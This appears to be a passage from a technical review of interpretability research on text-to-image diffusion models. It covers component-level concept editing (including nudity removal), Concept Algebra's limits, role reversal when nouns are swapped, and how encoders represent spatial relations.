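In Stable Diffusion 2.1, changing 10% of the components weakened or strengthened Van Gogh's style. Keeping only the components selected for artistic styles produced patterns without the original scene, while keeping only those for neon light produced glowing outlines. Keeping only those for nudity produced complete human figures. Removing 15% to 20% of the components eliminated nudity, but removing more than 30% could reduce overall image quality.

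The important components were not always those with the largest singular values, much as Franco and colleagues found for attention in language models. Different concepts mostly used different components, though related styles such as Van Gogh's and Monet's shared some. The selected components did not fully account for a concept. On prompts written to bypass safety measures, removing 20% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's components reduced the share of pictures with nudity from 97.9% to 41.1% in one benchmark and from 25.0% to 4.2% in another.

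Each component links a text direction to a picture direction, so this is a fairly literal map from subject to attributes. Weight symmetry is undefined here because the text and picture directions belong to different spaces. Bae and colleagues did not test whether the transpose maps picture features back to the text.

A method called Concept Algebra decomposes the image network's predictions instead, in a way that resembles PCA. A researcher writes prompts that vary one thing, such as the cuisine, and keep another constant, such as the food. The leading eigenvectors of the resulting predictions define a "cuisine" subspace. If $P$ projects onto this subspace, the edit is

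$$s_{\text{edit}} = (I-P)\,s_{\text{original}} + P\,s_{\text{new}}$$

where $s$ is the prediction for a prompt. This should change the cuisine and leave the food alone.

Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, found that the subspace often mixed cuisine with ingredient. They measured how well it grouped pictures by cuisine using a silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher for compact, well-separated groups. With one wording of the prompts, correcting for the effect of the ingredient raised the score from 0.33 to 0.61. With another, the correction raised it only from 0.61 to 0.63, so the components depended partly on the wording of the prompt.

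The mixing was worst for foods with strong regional ties, such as sushi, pasta and tacos. The score for these foods rose from −0.17 to 0.54 after the correction. An attempt to turn bread into Japanese cuisine produced sushi with a bread-like texture. Any similar study of facts faces this problem, because a subject and its attribute are associated in much the same way as sushi and Japan.

### Exchanging two nouns in a prompt

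Several studies swap the roles of two nouns in a prompt and compare the resulting pictures or the model's internal vectors. None of them measures a stored fact, because the prompts describe scenes, such as a bowl inside a cloth, and the model only has to draw what the text states. The swapped prompt usually describes a different scene, so a model that treats the two prompts alike makes the mistake Jeon and colleagues call "over-reversal".

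In *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Malakouti and Kovashka (2025) tested ten actions with the roles in both orders and found that models asked for a mouse chasing a cat tend to draw a cat chasing a mouse. The same models could draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is also a rare scene. Malakouti and Kovashka therefore attribute the reversal at least partly to the abundance of pictures of the opposite scene, not just to the rarity of the requested one.

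More balanced training doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) reports a test in which SD-XL was trained on cats and mice in both roles. When the prompt described a mouse chasing a cat, pictures with a missing animal fell from 12 to 4, but pictures with reversed roles rose from 2 to 6. Part of that rise may be because more pictures now contained both animals.

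Wu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Relation Rectification in Diffusion Model*, looked for the cause in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. They compared the vectors of the end-of-text token, which summarise the prompt, for prompts such as "The bowl is inside the cloth" and "The cloth is inside the bowl", and found a cosine similarity close to 1. When they masked this token, the model could no longer draw valid relations, whereas masking individual words changed little.

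The similarity may only reflect a large shared component. Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to push the two vectors apart. According to one automatic judge, this raised accuracy on spatial relations from 46.7% to 72.9%. The judge accepted only 84.9% of the reference pictures, so these figures are approximate. The network also learned from example pictures of each relation, so the improvement doesn't come only from separating the vectors. A test of state symmetry would instead compare "The bowl is inside the cloth" with "The cloth contains the bowl", which describe the same scene.

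Prompts that join two nouns with "and" avoid the problem, because their meaning doesn't depend on the order. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) used 400 prompts of the form "a cat and a dog", then swapped the animals and kept the same starting noise. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew only the first-mentioned animal in 46% of pictures and only the second in 20%. After the swap, the figures were 47% and 21.75%, so the preference followed the order and not the animal.

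CLIP's text encoder has a causal mask, so when "cat" comes before "dog" in a prompt, the vector for "dog" can contain information about "cat", but not the reverse. To test whether this causes the bias, Chen and colleagues replaced the second animal's vector with one from a prompt that mentioned only that animal. The ratio of pictures showing only the first animal to pictures showing only the second fell from 2.30 to 1.45. The mask seems to explain part of the bias, but the share of pictures with both animals also fell, from 12.25% to 7%.

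Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small models from scratch on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". One version used a fixed random vector for each word and had no information about word order, so swapping words in a prompt did not change the output. This model matched colours to shapes correctly in 41.5% of pictures. It got both the matching and the arrangement right in 20.7%, about half as many, as we would expect if it assigned the two objects to positions at random. Adding information about word positions raised the share with both right to 84.3%.

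With position information, one attention head used the relation word to mark where the first object belonged, and a later head drew the right shape there. Removing the first of these heads lowered accuracy on relations from 67% to 33%. A model with T5 as its encoder reached similar accuracy in a different way. Masking the relation word had little effect, but masking the second shape word lowered accuracy by 50%, compared with 15% for the first shape word. T5 had already encoded the relation in the vectors for the nouns, mostly in the second noun's.

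PCA and two other plotting methods separated the second noun's vectors by relation. Wang and colleagues then modelled each vector as a sum of parts for the two shapes, the second object's colour and the relation. The relation part accounted for 12.1% of the variance in T5's output and 21.3% after the image network's first transformation of the text. Subtracting the part for "lower left" and adding three times the part for "lower right" moved the objects to match the new relation without changing their shapes or colours.

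T5's encoder has no causal mask, so masking can't explain why the second noun carries more of the relation. It is unclear whether the cause is the noun's role or its position, because the subject of the relation always came first in training. The arrangement was also fragile, since inserting "the" before the second object reduced the T5 model's accuracy from 80.8% to 49.8%, while the model with random word vectors was unaffected.
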